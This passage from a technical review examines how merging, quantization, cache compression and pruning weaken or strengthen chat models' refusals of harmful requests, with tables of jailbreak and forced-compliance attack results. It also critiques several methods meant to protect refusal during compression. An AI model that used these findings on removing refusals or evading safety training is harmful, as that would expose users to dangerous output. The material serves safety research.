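Mistral fulfilled more harmful requests after either update. Its weaker starting point does not fully explain this. The same shift in log-odds that raised Mistral from 48.3% to 65.0% would have raised Llama from 17% to about 29%, but Llama's rate did not rise. The mathematics training must have interfered more with Mistral's refusals, perhaps because fewer parts of the model supported them.

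The choice of merging method made little difference in Ma and colleagues' tests, where results were within about 3.5 points of one another. The methods Choudhary and colleagues used differed by as much as 40 points in refusal after the smaller refusal training. The spread was probably smaller in Ma and colleagues' tests because they added only one update at a time, so there were no disagreements between updates for TIES and DARE-TIES to resolve.

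The same models gave very different results when the requests were disguised. Ma and colleagues put 50 of the requests into six public jailbreak templates and, for each request, scored whichever of the six replies refused least. The mathematics merges of Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 66% to 76% of these requests, compared with 22% to 24% for those of Llama. But the unmerged Qwen model had already fulfilled 76%, so the merge did not create the weakness. Gemma-2-9B fulfilled 64% of disguised requests before a mathematics merge and 60% afterwards, but only 2% of plain requests both times.

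Qwen2.5-14B may have lost some resistance, because its rate rose from 54% to 70%, a difference of eight replies out of 50. Testing only the merged models would have made merging look responsible for weaknesses that mostly existed beforehand.

### What size and overlap predict

The results with added skills show that the loss of refusal depends on the other updates in the merge as well as on the safety update's share. Ma and colleagues tested whether their direction could identify dangerous updates before a merge.

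The researchers subtracted the weights of a model with its refusals removed from those of the original chat model, and used the strongest patterns in the difference to define a "safety subspace". They then measured each added update's overlap with this subspace, meaning the share of the update's squared size that lay within it. The overlap was about 0.001 for updates for mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law. It was 0.99 for an update from a model whose refusals had been removed by the same procedure.

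This apparent separation does not hold for models that lost their refusals in other ways. The table shows five merges with Qwen2.5-7B, all at a coefficient of 0.6. The unmerged chat model fulfilled about 20% of the harmful requests.

| Added model | Overlap | Attack success, added model alone | Attack success, merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for programming | 0.001 | – | 24% |
| Trained on ordinary instructions | 0.034 | – | 28% |
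| Refusals removed by the same procedure | 0.99 | 61% | 46% |
| Refusals removed by another procedure | 0.32 | 68% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned to stop refusing | 0.001 | 63% | 47% |

The model in the last row had no more overlap than the programming model, yet merging it more than doubled the attack success rate. Its update was also small, about an eighth the size of the change that removed refusals from the reference model. Another added model had an update about eight times as large and an overlap of 0.003, but it fulfilled only 21% of harmful requests on its own and did not weaken refusal in the merge.

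Size and overlap therefore help describe how much of a safety update remains after merging, but they cannot rule out that another update will counteract it. The subspace contains the directions of one edit that removes refusal, but other training can remove refusal through different directions. Two updates with unrelated weight changes can also push a model toward different replies to the same prompt, as the refusal and grading updates did in the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues.

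Testing each added model on harmful requests predicted the damage from merging better than comparing weights did. Among the models without refusals, those that fulfilled more harmful requests on their own also did more damage in the merge. The same test would have identified the mathematics update for Mistral as a risk. Adding a single update at a coefficient of one reproduces the fine-tuned model it came from, and that model fulfilled 65.2% of the harmful requests.

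## Experiments on why refusal changes when the update survives

In most models, 4-bit quantization probably leaves the safety update largely intact, yet some quantized models refuse less than their originals and others refuse more. Refusal might be so sensitive that any weight error as large as 4-bit rounding would shift it in the same direction in a given model, or the effect might depend on exactly which weights rounding raises and which it lowers. Kaya tested this by adding artificial errors to the weights of chat models, matching the size of the real rounding errors.

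### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya converted Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to 4 bits by plain rounding, with one scale for every 64 weights. Each original model and its quantized copy answered the same prompts, always choosing the most probable next token, and a judge model labelled both replies.

In the first of two main tests, the "forced start", the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had to continue that reply. A copy of the same model with its refusals removed generated these openings. In the second test, the "free start", the models received 400 jailbreak prompts from a public collection and began their own replies.

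Kaya also made 8-bit copies to see how much the judge's labels change when quantization does almost no damage. These copies predicted ordinary text as well as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their forced-start replies were identical to the original's. The judge's label changed for 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts. These changes largely cancelled out, so the rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. A changed label on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of an effect, and Kaya looked for shifts in the overall rate instead. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) supports this caution. It found that, in two models that make simple decisions, 8-bit copies changed about 1% to 2% more decisions than restarting the same model did.

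The table shows how 4-bit quantization changed the share of harmful requests or jailbreak prompts that each model fulfilled, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these shifts are statistically significant. Once its reply had begun by complying, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%.

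Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it had not become better at recognising harm. A general loss of ability does not explain the two shifts either. Of the three models, Llama lost the least ability to predict ordinary text, yet it had the largest shift. Qwen2.5-3B lost more of this ability in the MXFP4 format than in the default 4-bit format, but its forced-start rate hardly changed.

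### False rounding errors of the same size

The weight of 0.024 that rounds to 0.02 has an error of −0.004. In Kaya's "mirror" copy, every error had the opposite sign, so this weight became 0.028. Three shuffled copies had the real errors moved to other weights in the same group of 64. Three others used random noise, scaled so that each row of a matrix changed by the same overall amount as in real rounding. Kaya also made copies with half and twice the real error.

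| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three copies) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise (three copies) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

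The random copies raised compliance in some cases and lowered it in others, with an average change close to zero in both models. Reversing the real error reversed the direction of the estimated shift, although neither reversed result is significant by itself. Compliance changed almost in proportion to the size of the real error, rising by about 4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen and falling by about 7.2 in Llama. Half the error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but barely changed its predictions of ordinary text, so a routine quality check would probably miss the change.

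A simple approximation accounts for most of this pattern. Let m be the margin by which a model favours refusing a request over answering it, E the rounding error and a the factor that scales it. For small errors:

m(W + aE) ≈ m(W) + a · ⟨g, E⟩

Here g lists how strongly m responds to each weight, and the angle brackets again mean multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. Reversing the sign of E reverses the change in the margin, and doubling E doubles it. Shuffling E pairs the errors with different entries of g, so the sum is as likely to be positive as negative. Two quantizers with equally large errors can therefore have different effects. In Kaya's tests, AWQ raised Qwen's forced-start rate by 4.8 points, but llama.cpp's Q4_K_M lowered it by a non-significant 1.2 points.

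The evidence for this explanation is weaker in Llama. All three shuffled copies made it less compliant, by an average of 4.8 points, or nearly half the real shift. MXFP4 cut compliance by 16.0 points, even though its errors are almost unrelated to those of the default format (cosine similarity 0.07). Some of Llama's shift may therefore be a general response to errors of this kind. Kaya estimates that up to a third of the shift does not depend on the sign of the error. But AWQ and Q4_K_M did not make Llama less compliant, so a general response cannot be the whole explanation.

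The controls do not completely rule out erasure in Qwen. If rounding had removed part of the safety update, the error would contain that part with its sign reversed. Adding the error would then weaken refusal, and subtracting it would strengthen refusal, as happened here. Compressing the model from before safety fine-tuning would have settled this, but Kaya studied only the chat models. Erasure still seems unlikely, because MXFP4 had larger errors and did not make Qwen more compliant. Erasure also cannot explain Llama's shift towards more refusal.

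These results come from three small models, with one reply per prompt and six random copies for each shift. Kaya chose the free-start test after seeing large effects on 200 other prompts. On the new prompts, Llama's effect held up but fell from 14.5 to 10.3 points, while an apparent 10-point rise in Qwen3-4B shrank to 3.8. The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is also uncertain. Kaya's own labels put it at 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), partly because the judge treated cut-off replies differently.

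### Stable safety under random weight changes

Earlier work seemed to show that refusal withstands weight errors well. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, changed the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights along random directions and measured the attack success rate at each point:

f(α) = S(W + αd)

S is the attack success rate, and d is a random direction they scaled to the size of each layer's weights. At α = 0.1, the change is a tenth as large as the weights. They tested each altered model on 80 plainly harmful requests and looked for refusal phrases in the replies.

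All four models stayed safe within what Peng and colleagues call the "safety basin", a region around their original weights. Refusal collapsed abruptly at the edge of this region, while general ability declined gradually as the weight changes grew.

The default 4-bit error in Kaya's models was about 9% of the size of a typical matrix, or roughly α = 0.09. Peng and colleagues tested values up to 0.5, beyond which the models broke down completely. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more direct comparison for Qwen2.5-7B. With random noise of standard deviation 0.003 added to every weight, the model's average safety score on plain harmful requests was still at least 0.9. A 4-bit step of 0.008 produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0023, so random errors of that size should be harmless to such a model on average.

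This agrees with the near-zero average of Kaya's random copies. Real rounding, however, adds one particular error, which can behave differently from the average random error. *AsFT* (2025), a paper on protecting safety during fine-tuning, defines the basin using random directions, so a model can be inside it and still be vulnerable in a direction that random sampling would almost never find.

Peng and colleagues found such directions by fine-tuning. Training on just ten harmful examples raised Llama-2's attack success rate from almost zero to 90%. This training probably changed the weights far less than 4-bit rounding would, judging by the earlier measurements of fine-tuning updates.

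The results also depend on the prompts. Kaya's jailbreaks already succeeded almost half the time against Llama, while the plain requests in the basin tests almost never succeeded against the unaltered models. Peng and colleagues found that jailbreak results were very sensitive to small weight changes, and some slightly altered models resisted the attacks much better than the original.

That improvement is probably specific to their jailbreaks. An automated search had fitted many of them to the exact original weights, so almost any change to the weights could spoil them. The Llama-2 test also used only six prompts, and only four of those worked on the unaltered model. Kaya's more general jailbreaks did not produce the same improvement, and one random-noise copy of Llama fulfilled 6.5 percentage points more of them.

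### The refusal direction in compressed models

Several researchers have looked for the cause inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, known as its activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends largely on one direction in these activations. To find it, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones:

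r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Removing this "refusal direction" from the activations makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) repeated this procedure on compressed copies of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Every compressed model still had a direction that controlled refusal. Its cosine similarity to the original model's direction was at least 0.99 after 8-bit quantization or 4-bit AWQ, and between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning half of the weights.

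They conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves this direction. But they measured attack success only for the pruned models, and those results do not follow the cosine similarity closely. The table shows two of their tests, each with 100 requests. In one, the requests were plain and did not include the usual chat template, which may be why the unpruned Llama-2 fulfilled as many as 16% of them. In the other, each request ended with a string of characters designed to prevent refusal.

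| Model | Pruning method and sample text | Cosine similarity | Plain requests fulfilled | Requests with added string fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B | Magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
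| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

Two pruned versions of Llama-2 had almost the same cosine similarity, about 0.35, but one fulfilled 17% of plain requests and the other 60%. In Llama-3, the version whose direction changed less was easier to attack.

Some of the change in direction may also come from the measurement. For each model, Chhabra and Khalili chose the layer and token position where the direction controlled refusal best. In most pruned models the chosen position differed from the original model's, so they compared directions from two different points in the prompt. The one pruned model with the same layer and position as the original had the highest similarity, 0.90.

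Their proposed repair, called AIRD, strengthens the original refusal direction in one layer of the pruned model:

W(repaired) = W(pruned) + α r rᵀ W(pruned)

Here rᵀ is r written as a row, and the added term increases the part of the layer's output along r. This repair cut most attack success rates, by up to 41% of their previous value, while scores on five general tests changed by no more than two points. The absolute reductions were often modest. For example, a 20% cut takes the magnitude-pruned Llama-2 from 60% to about 48% on plain requests. The pruned model regained some refusals even though its own refusal direction did not move back towards the original, which makes the change in direction a less convincing cause of the loss.

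Kadadekar similarly examined the models from the earlier audit and their AWQ and GPTQ copies. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every quantized copy, including those that appeared to have lost most of their refusals. Kadadekar also identified "safety-associated" neurons, the 5% of units in each examined layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization caused 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in the others. But this was true across the quantized copies in general, so it did not help identify the ones that refused less.

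The refusal audit changed software, which may partly explain why refusals collapsed while the directions stayed stable. The internal tests avoided this problem by using unquantized models loaded from Hugging Face as their baseline.

### Why a preserved direction does not guarantee refusal

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, not how far a particular request lies along them. Suppose that harmful requests have an average position of 6 along the refusal direction, harmless requests average 1, and the model refuses anything above 4. It therefore refuses a jailbreak at 4.5. If quantization lowers every position by 1, the averages become 5 and 0. Their difference is still 5, so the measured refusal direction is unchanged, but the jailbreak is now at 3.5 and the model answers it.

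Kaya measured these positions directly, but they did not predict behaviour well. In Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start test, 4-bit rounding made the model more compliant and lowered the average position by 0.80, as expected. However, one random-noise copy lowered it by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, and neither change made the model significantly more compliant. On the jailbreak prompts, the average position fell by 1.42 in the default 4-bit copy without a significant change in behaviour. In Llama, doubling the rounding error produced the largest fall in compliance but moved the position in the direction associated with more compliance.

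Refusal may change even when the update survives because it depends on more than one direction in the model's activations. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can control refusal. It also describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separate a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful.

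The later layers also have to turn this signal into words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations can clearly reveal that a reply is harmful even when the model is far into writing it. The signal was easiest to read after the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A compressed model could likewise keep a clear internal sign of harm but fail to act on it. Masud and Shefa's preference experiment suggests the same gap, since an internal shift survived better than the behaviour it produced.

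### Lost refusals with every weight intact

Quantizing the key-value cache gives the clearest proof that a model can lose refusals without losing its safety update. A language model writes one token at a time and repeatedly refers back to earlier text. For each earlier token, an attention layer computes a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which contains the information to pass on. The program stores these in the cache so that it does not have to compute them again for each new token. The attention layer then calculates:

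output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q is the new token's query, K and V are the stored keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the match scores between the query and the keys into shares that add up to one. Storing K and V in fewer bits saves memory in long conversations and leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it introduces errors into these calculations.

Xu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while its perplexity barely changed. They counted refusals that turned into compliance but not compliance that turned into refusal, so some of this loss could be the kind of random change that Kaya found at 8 bits. Random change is unlikely to explain most of it, because by the same measure Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 4 bits, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.2% with a uniform 8-bit cache.

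Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite combination with a 3-bit cache. Its predictions became much worse, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

The losses were much larger in some other models. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, but its perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits, so the lost refusals were part of a general breakdown. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Models can also lose refusals in ordinary use. In vLLM, one standard 8-bit floating-point cache format turned 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals into compliance, compared with 7.1% for a format with more precise digits.

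Xu and colleagues trace much of the damage to small entries that share a scale with much larger ones. A 3-bit format has eight allowed values. If the largest entry in a key ranges over 70 units, these values are 10 units apart, so an entry that ranges over only 4 units is rounded to one or two of them. If refusal depends on that small entry, the model loses information about harm while most of its predictions remain good.

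To test this, they quantized the cache of one layer at a time and gave each entry its own scale. Separate scales prevented 77% of the lost refusals in the layer where quantization did the most harm in Mistral-7B, and 55% in the equivalent layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Keeping the first two layers' caches at 16 bits reduced Qwen's total loss at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%, so nearly all of the damage began in those two layers. Mistral had no single weak point. For 12 of its 32 layers, quantizing that layer's cache alone to 3 bits reversed more than 10% of refusals. The best remedy, a separate scale for each group of 64 entries, only reduced Mistral's loss from 15.2% to 7.3%.

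Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou argue in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* that refusal is concentrated in some models and distributed in others because developers trained them differently after pretraining. The eleven public models they compare also differ in many other ways, so the comparison gives limited support for this explanation.

Some programs save memory by deleting tokens from the cache instead of rounding them, which also leaves every weight unchanged. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that one such method, SnapKV, raised jailbreak success from 44.0% to 50.6% in one test and from 29.9% to 63.2% in another. The proposed explanation is that the jailbreak's elaborate framing attracts most of the attention, so the program discards the words that make the request harmful, and the later layers then have too little evidence to produce a refusal.

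### Narrow decision margins

An error changes a model's choice only if it is large enough to overturn the model's preference. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) states that, for single tokens, another token replaces the top-scoring one only if the error shifts their relative scores by at least the original gap between them. In a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-32B, the top-scoring token changed in 8.3% to 12.7% of cases, depending on the text.

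If quantization adds a random error with a standard deviation of σ to a margin m, the chance of reversing the decision is:

P(change) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. The chance is about 31% for a margin of half σ, 16% for a margin of σ, 2.3% for twice σ and 0.003% for four times σ. Random error should therefore affect borderline jailbreaks long before it affects plain harmful requests.

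*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score replies, so the margin between any two replies can be measured. Between 88.9% and 100% of the changed decisions had margins below 2σ. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, also found that the original margin was a good predictor of which decisions would change under compression.

Other kinds of answers show the same pattern. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* that up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased after quantization while the overall bias score stayed the same. They also found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), one 4-bit method changed 8% to 16% of answers on a difficult knowledge test but 3% to 6% on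 an easier one.

Margins explain which decisions are likely to change, but not which way the refusal rate will move. If a model refuses about half of the prompts in a test, random error should turn about as many refusals into compliance as compliance into refusals. Llama fulfilled 45% of Kaya's jailbreak prompts before quantization, so narrow margins alone would have produced many changes but little net change in the refusal rate. A fall of 10 points requires an error that pushes many margins in the same direction.

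The random model can also underestimate how many decisions change. *The Vulnerability Window* tested Qwen2.5-3B as a judge that compares replies. Plain 4-bit rounding changed 37.6% of its decisions, while the random model predicted 23.6%. Many of the extra changes were in decisions with margins of three to five times σ, which random error should almost never reverse. Kaya cites a similar result on refusal from Razan and Shivam (2026). They found that random noise underpredicted changes in the first token of a reply, although the weakest refusals were still the ones that broke.

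### The first words of a reply

Small errors can have an unusually large effect at the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens. A model that begins with "I cannot" will usually refuse, while one that begins with "Sure, here is" will often comply. If the two openings are almost equally probable, a slight change in their scores can switch the reply from refusal to compliance, or the reverse.

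Kaya's results for Llama fit this explanation. When Kaya started Llama's replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the 10.3-point shift almost disappeared, leaving a non-significant fall of 1.3 points. Rounding seems to have affected how Llama opened its replies more than how it continued them.

Qwen2.5-3B is harder to fit. On the 562 harmful requests, its rate of harmful replies rose whether or not Kaya supplied the opening:

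| Compliant tokens supplied | Original | 4-bit copy | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 4.3% | 1.0 |
| Two | 10.9% | 17.6% | 0.6 |
| Eight | 18.0% | 24.2% | 0.4 |

In log-odds, the effect was largest when the model wrote its own opening, which suggests that the first words were the most vulnerable. But that result depends on only 19 requests whose labels changed. The effect also remained after eight compliant tokens, so rounding must also have made Qwen less likely to switch to refusing once it had started to comply.

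The cache experiments give similarly mixed results. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's replies always diverged from the original's at the first token, while Mistral-7B's diverged anywhere from the first token to the 31st. Kadadekar found that changes in the model's uncertainty about the first token did not distinguish the quantized copies that lost refusals from those that kept them.

Safety training can extend beyond the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training order that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. This order also made models more resistant to compliant openings like those in Kaya's forced-start test. Such training might help a model recover when quantization changes its first words, but a rounding error that weakens refusal throughout the reply could still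 do harm.

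## Attempts to protect refusal during compression

Most compression methods are designed to keep a model's weights or outputs as close as possible to the original's. Several recent ones are designed to protect refusal or the whole fine-tuning update, and each is based on an assumption about how compression damages them. If such a method works, that is evidence for the assumption, unless a simpler change would have worked equally well.

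### Rounding that favours the update

Yu and colleagues designed Delta-Aware Quantization (DAQ) to prevent erasure. Many quantizers choose the scale that gives the smallest squared error, and the starting weights cancel out of that calculation. DAQ brings them back in. For each group of weights, it tries a range of scales around the default and keeps the one with the highest score on one of two measures:

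sign score = share of weights for which Q(W(after)) − W(before) has the same sign as ΔW

cosine score = cosine similarity between Q(W(after)) − W(before) and ΔW

If rounding returns a changed weight to its starting value, the sign score counts that weight as a failure. Both measures can be computed without sample text.

The DAQ experiments used DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, fine-tuned to reply in a distinctive conversational style and stored in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. They scored style and general ability from 0 to 2 but did not test refusal. The table shows the results with one scale per block of weights. Each search had three possible ranges, and the table gives the lowest style score for squared error and the highest for the two DAQ measures.

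| Version | Size of rounding error | Signs kept | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Fine-tuned, 16-bit | 0 | 100% | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| FP8, default scale | 48,641 | 54.5% | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| FP8, smallest squared error | 28,634 | 52.3% | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| FP8, best sign score | 66,939 | 77.3% | 1.718 | 1.380 |
| FP8, best cosine score | 57,445 | 65.5% | 1.647 | 1.463 |

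The version with the smallest error lost nearly all of the learned style, while the one with the largest error kept it. Default rounding also returned general ability to about the starting model's level. Both results suggest that rounding erased the fine-tuning. This is surprising because most other experiments found little damage at 8 bits.

The format of the starting weights probably explains this. DeepSeek released them in FP8, and Yu and colleagues converted them to 16 bits before fine-tuning. The weights therefore began almost exactly on the allowed values of an FP8 format, in the middle of their rounding intervals. The argument that small updates survive on average depends on weights being spread across those intervals. These weights were not, so a quantizer that recovers the original scale rounds every slightly changed weight back to its starting value. A quantizer that chooses its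 scale to minimize squared error would tend to recover the original one, because the fine-tuned weights are still close to their starting values.

DAQ may have worked largely by moving away from the old scale. A random search over scales would test this, but the comparisons do not include one. DAQ's benefit could be much smaller for a model released in 16 bits, because its weights do not start on allowed values.

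The cosine score is also harder to interpret than ρ, the surviving share used earlier, because a low value doesn't by itself show that the update was erased. The score compares the update with a difference that contains the whole rounding error. Even if the update were fully intact, an unrelated error four times as large would reduce the cosine to 0.24, about the same as the 0.239 that Yu and colleagues measured with default rounding.

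### Pushing the model away from its starting point

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, work with the model's predictions instead of its weights. They also assume that quantization moves a model back towards its starting point. Their method rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits, after multiplying each by a matrix that makes it easier to round:

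Wx = (WT)(T⁻¹x)

Without rounding, T has no effect on the output, so choosing T only changes which rounding errors occur. They choose it by minimising a loss with two parts:

loss = KL(tuned ‖ quantized) − α · KL(start ‖ quantized)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term pulls the quantized model's next-token predictions towards those of the fine-tuned model. The second pushes them away from those of the starting model, and α (set to 0.75) controls its strength. The first term uses the 500 tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns the highest probabilities, and the second uses the 500 on which the two models differ most.

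The method extends OSTQuant, which has only the pull, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the push. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test.

| Model | Starting model | Fine-tuned | 4-bit, pull only | 4-bit, pull and push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

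The push recovered about half of the loss in Llama-3.1-8B. It barely changed that model's score on a general knowledge test, so the gain seems specific to safety questions. The gains in the other two models are too small to mean much. When Wee and colleagues varied the number of tokens in the push for Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 57.0% with 5 tokens, 58.4% with 10 and 57.4% with 50. They chose the final settings using the same test.

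The original loss of accuracy could also come from a general decline rather than the erasure of safety training. With the pull alone, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.1 points on SafetyBench and 5.5 points on general knowledge.

Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor guide to refusal, as the results for the model with its refusals removed showed. Wee and colleagues report attack success only for Qwen2-7B, where their method did better than the other 4-bit methods. They used Wikipedia text to choose T and left other calibration data to future work. On Wikipedia text, most differences between a chat model and its starting model probably have little to do with harmful requests.

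The loss can also make a quantized model more likely to refuse than the fine-tuned model. Suppose the fine-tuned model begins a reply with a refusal 90% of the time and the starting model 30% of the time. If the quantized model matches the fine-tuned one, the loss is −0.77. If it refuses 99% of the time, the loss falls to −1.82. According to an appendix to the paper, an exact match is best when α is 1 and the loss covers all tokens, but the same example contradicts this, because the loss keeps falling as compliance becomes less likely. In the paper's test of that version, perplexity rose to about 69,000. Restricting the push away from the starting model to 500 tokens kept perplexity near 8.4, but the tests did not cover whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

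### Keeping selected weights precise

A different approach assumes that refusal depends on particular weights. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, score each weight by how strongly it affects two kinds of text:

safety score = I(harmful requests) − β · I(ordinary instructions)

I is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight, estimated from 128 examples of each kind, and β is usually 1. They add a similar score for social bias, keep the 60% of weights with the highest scores at 16 bits, and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

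The table shows their results for three chat models. Do-Not-Answer contains 939 harmful requests in English. MultiJail contains 315 harmful requests in each of several languages, and a judge model labelled the replies as safe, unsafe or invalid.

| Model | Test | Unquantized | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Do-Not-Answer, attack success | 5.4% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
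| Gemma-7B | MultiJail, Korean, safe | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Do-Not-Answer, attack success | 6.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail, Korean, safe | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail, Arabic, safe | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Do-Not-Answer, attack success | 3.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiJail, Korean, safe | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |

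The largest improvements are the hardest to explain. Keeping some weights at their original values removes part of the rounding error, so the protected model should normally behave more like the original. But the protected Llama gave safe replies to 66% of the Korean requests, compared with 15% for the original and 10% for ordinary AWQ. Preserving the original's refusals can't account for that increase. The errors in the remaining weights could happen to push strongly towards refusal, but a difference in how the models were run seems more likely.

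The method also uses a lot of memory. With 60% of weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. An ordinary 8-bit copy is smaller, and in the same study one 8-bit method changed the share of safe replies to the English MultiJail requests by at most about one percentage point. Keeping only 20% of weights at 16 bits would reduce the average to 6.4 bits.

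Al Hakim and colleagues tried protecting smaller shares of Llama's weights. Attack success on Do-Not-Answer was 4.3% with 60% protected, 5.1% with 40% and 4.8% with 20%. When they chose the weights with the scoring rule from *Q-resafe*, the rates were 3.8%, 4.0% and 3.4%. Perhaps the top 20% under either rule includes all the weights that refusal depends on, or the choice of weights hardly matters. Protecting a random 20% would help to distinguish these explanations, but their main safety comparisons have no such control. In a test of social bias, they did reverse the score to protect the weights that mattered least for fairness. The model became less fair than with ordinary AWQ, so the choice of weights seems to matter at least for bias.

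*Q-resafe* includes a similar experiment, which keeps safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4. Under six sampling settings, ordinary 4-bit AWQ raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat by 4 to 17 points, and protecting the safety-critical weights kept the rate within about one point of the original model's. But 8-bit AWQ raised the rate nearly as much, by 3 to 16 points. Rounding errors are about sixteen times smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so something other than rounding may have caused much of the increase. This experiment had no random control either.

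### Retraining after quantization

The main method in *Q-resafe* retrains the quantized model. It gives each prompt to the original model and its quantized copy, then uses DPO to train the copy to make the original's reply more probable and its own less probable. It learns these changes as a LoRA update and rounds them to the quantized model's format. It trains only the weights with the highest safety scores, which it recalculates at regular intervals using the method from Wei and colleagues' pruning experiments.

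With this method, the 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the original model and 17% to 42% for three other quantization methods that also involve training. Gemma-7B's rate was 10.1%, compared with 9.2% for the original and 21% to 39% for the other methods.

The default is to update 60% of the weights, although the paper describes updating only the most essential ones. The table shows how changing this share affected Llama.

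| Share of weights retrained | Attack success | Conversation (out of 10) | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 | – |

Retraining every weight gave the best results for both safety and conversation, so selecting weights only saved time. Ordinary DPO on the same kind of data also did as well as the full method. Its rates for two quantized models were 1.5% and 2.4%, compared with 1.6% and 2.4% for the full method. The repair seems to come from the preference training, so retraining a random 60% of the weights might have worked too. These results can be explained without assuming that refusal depends on a small set of weights.

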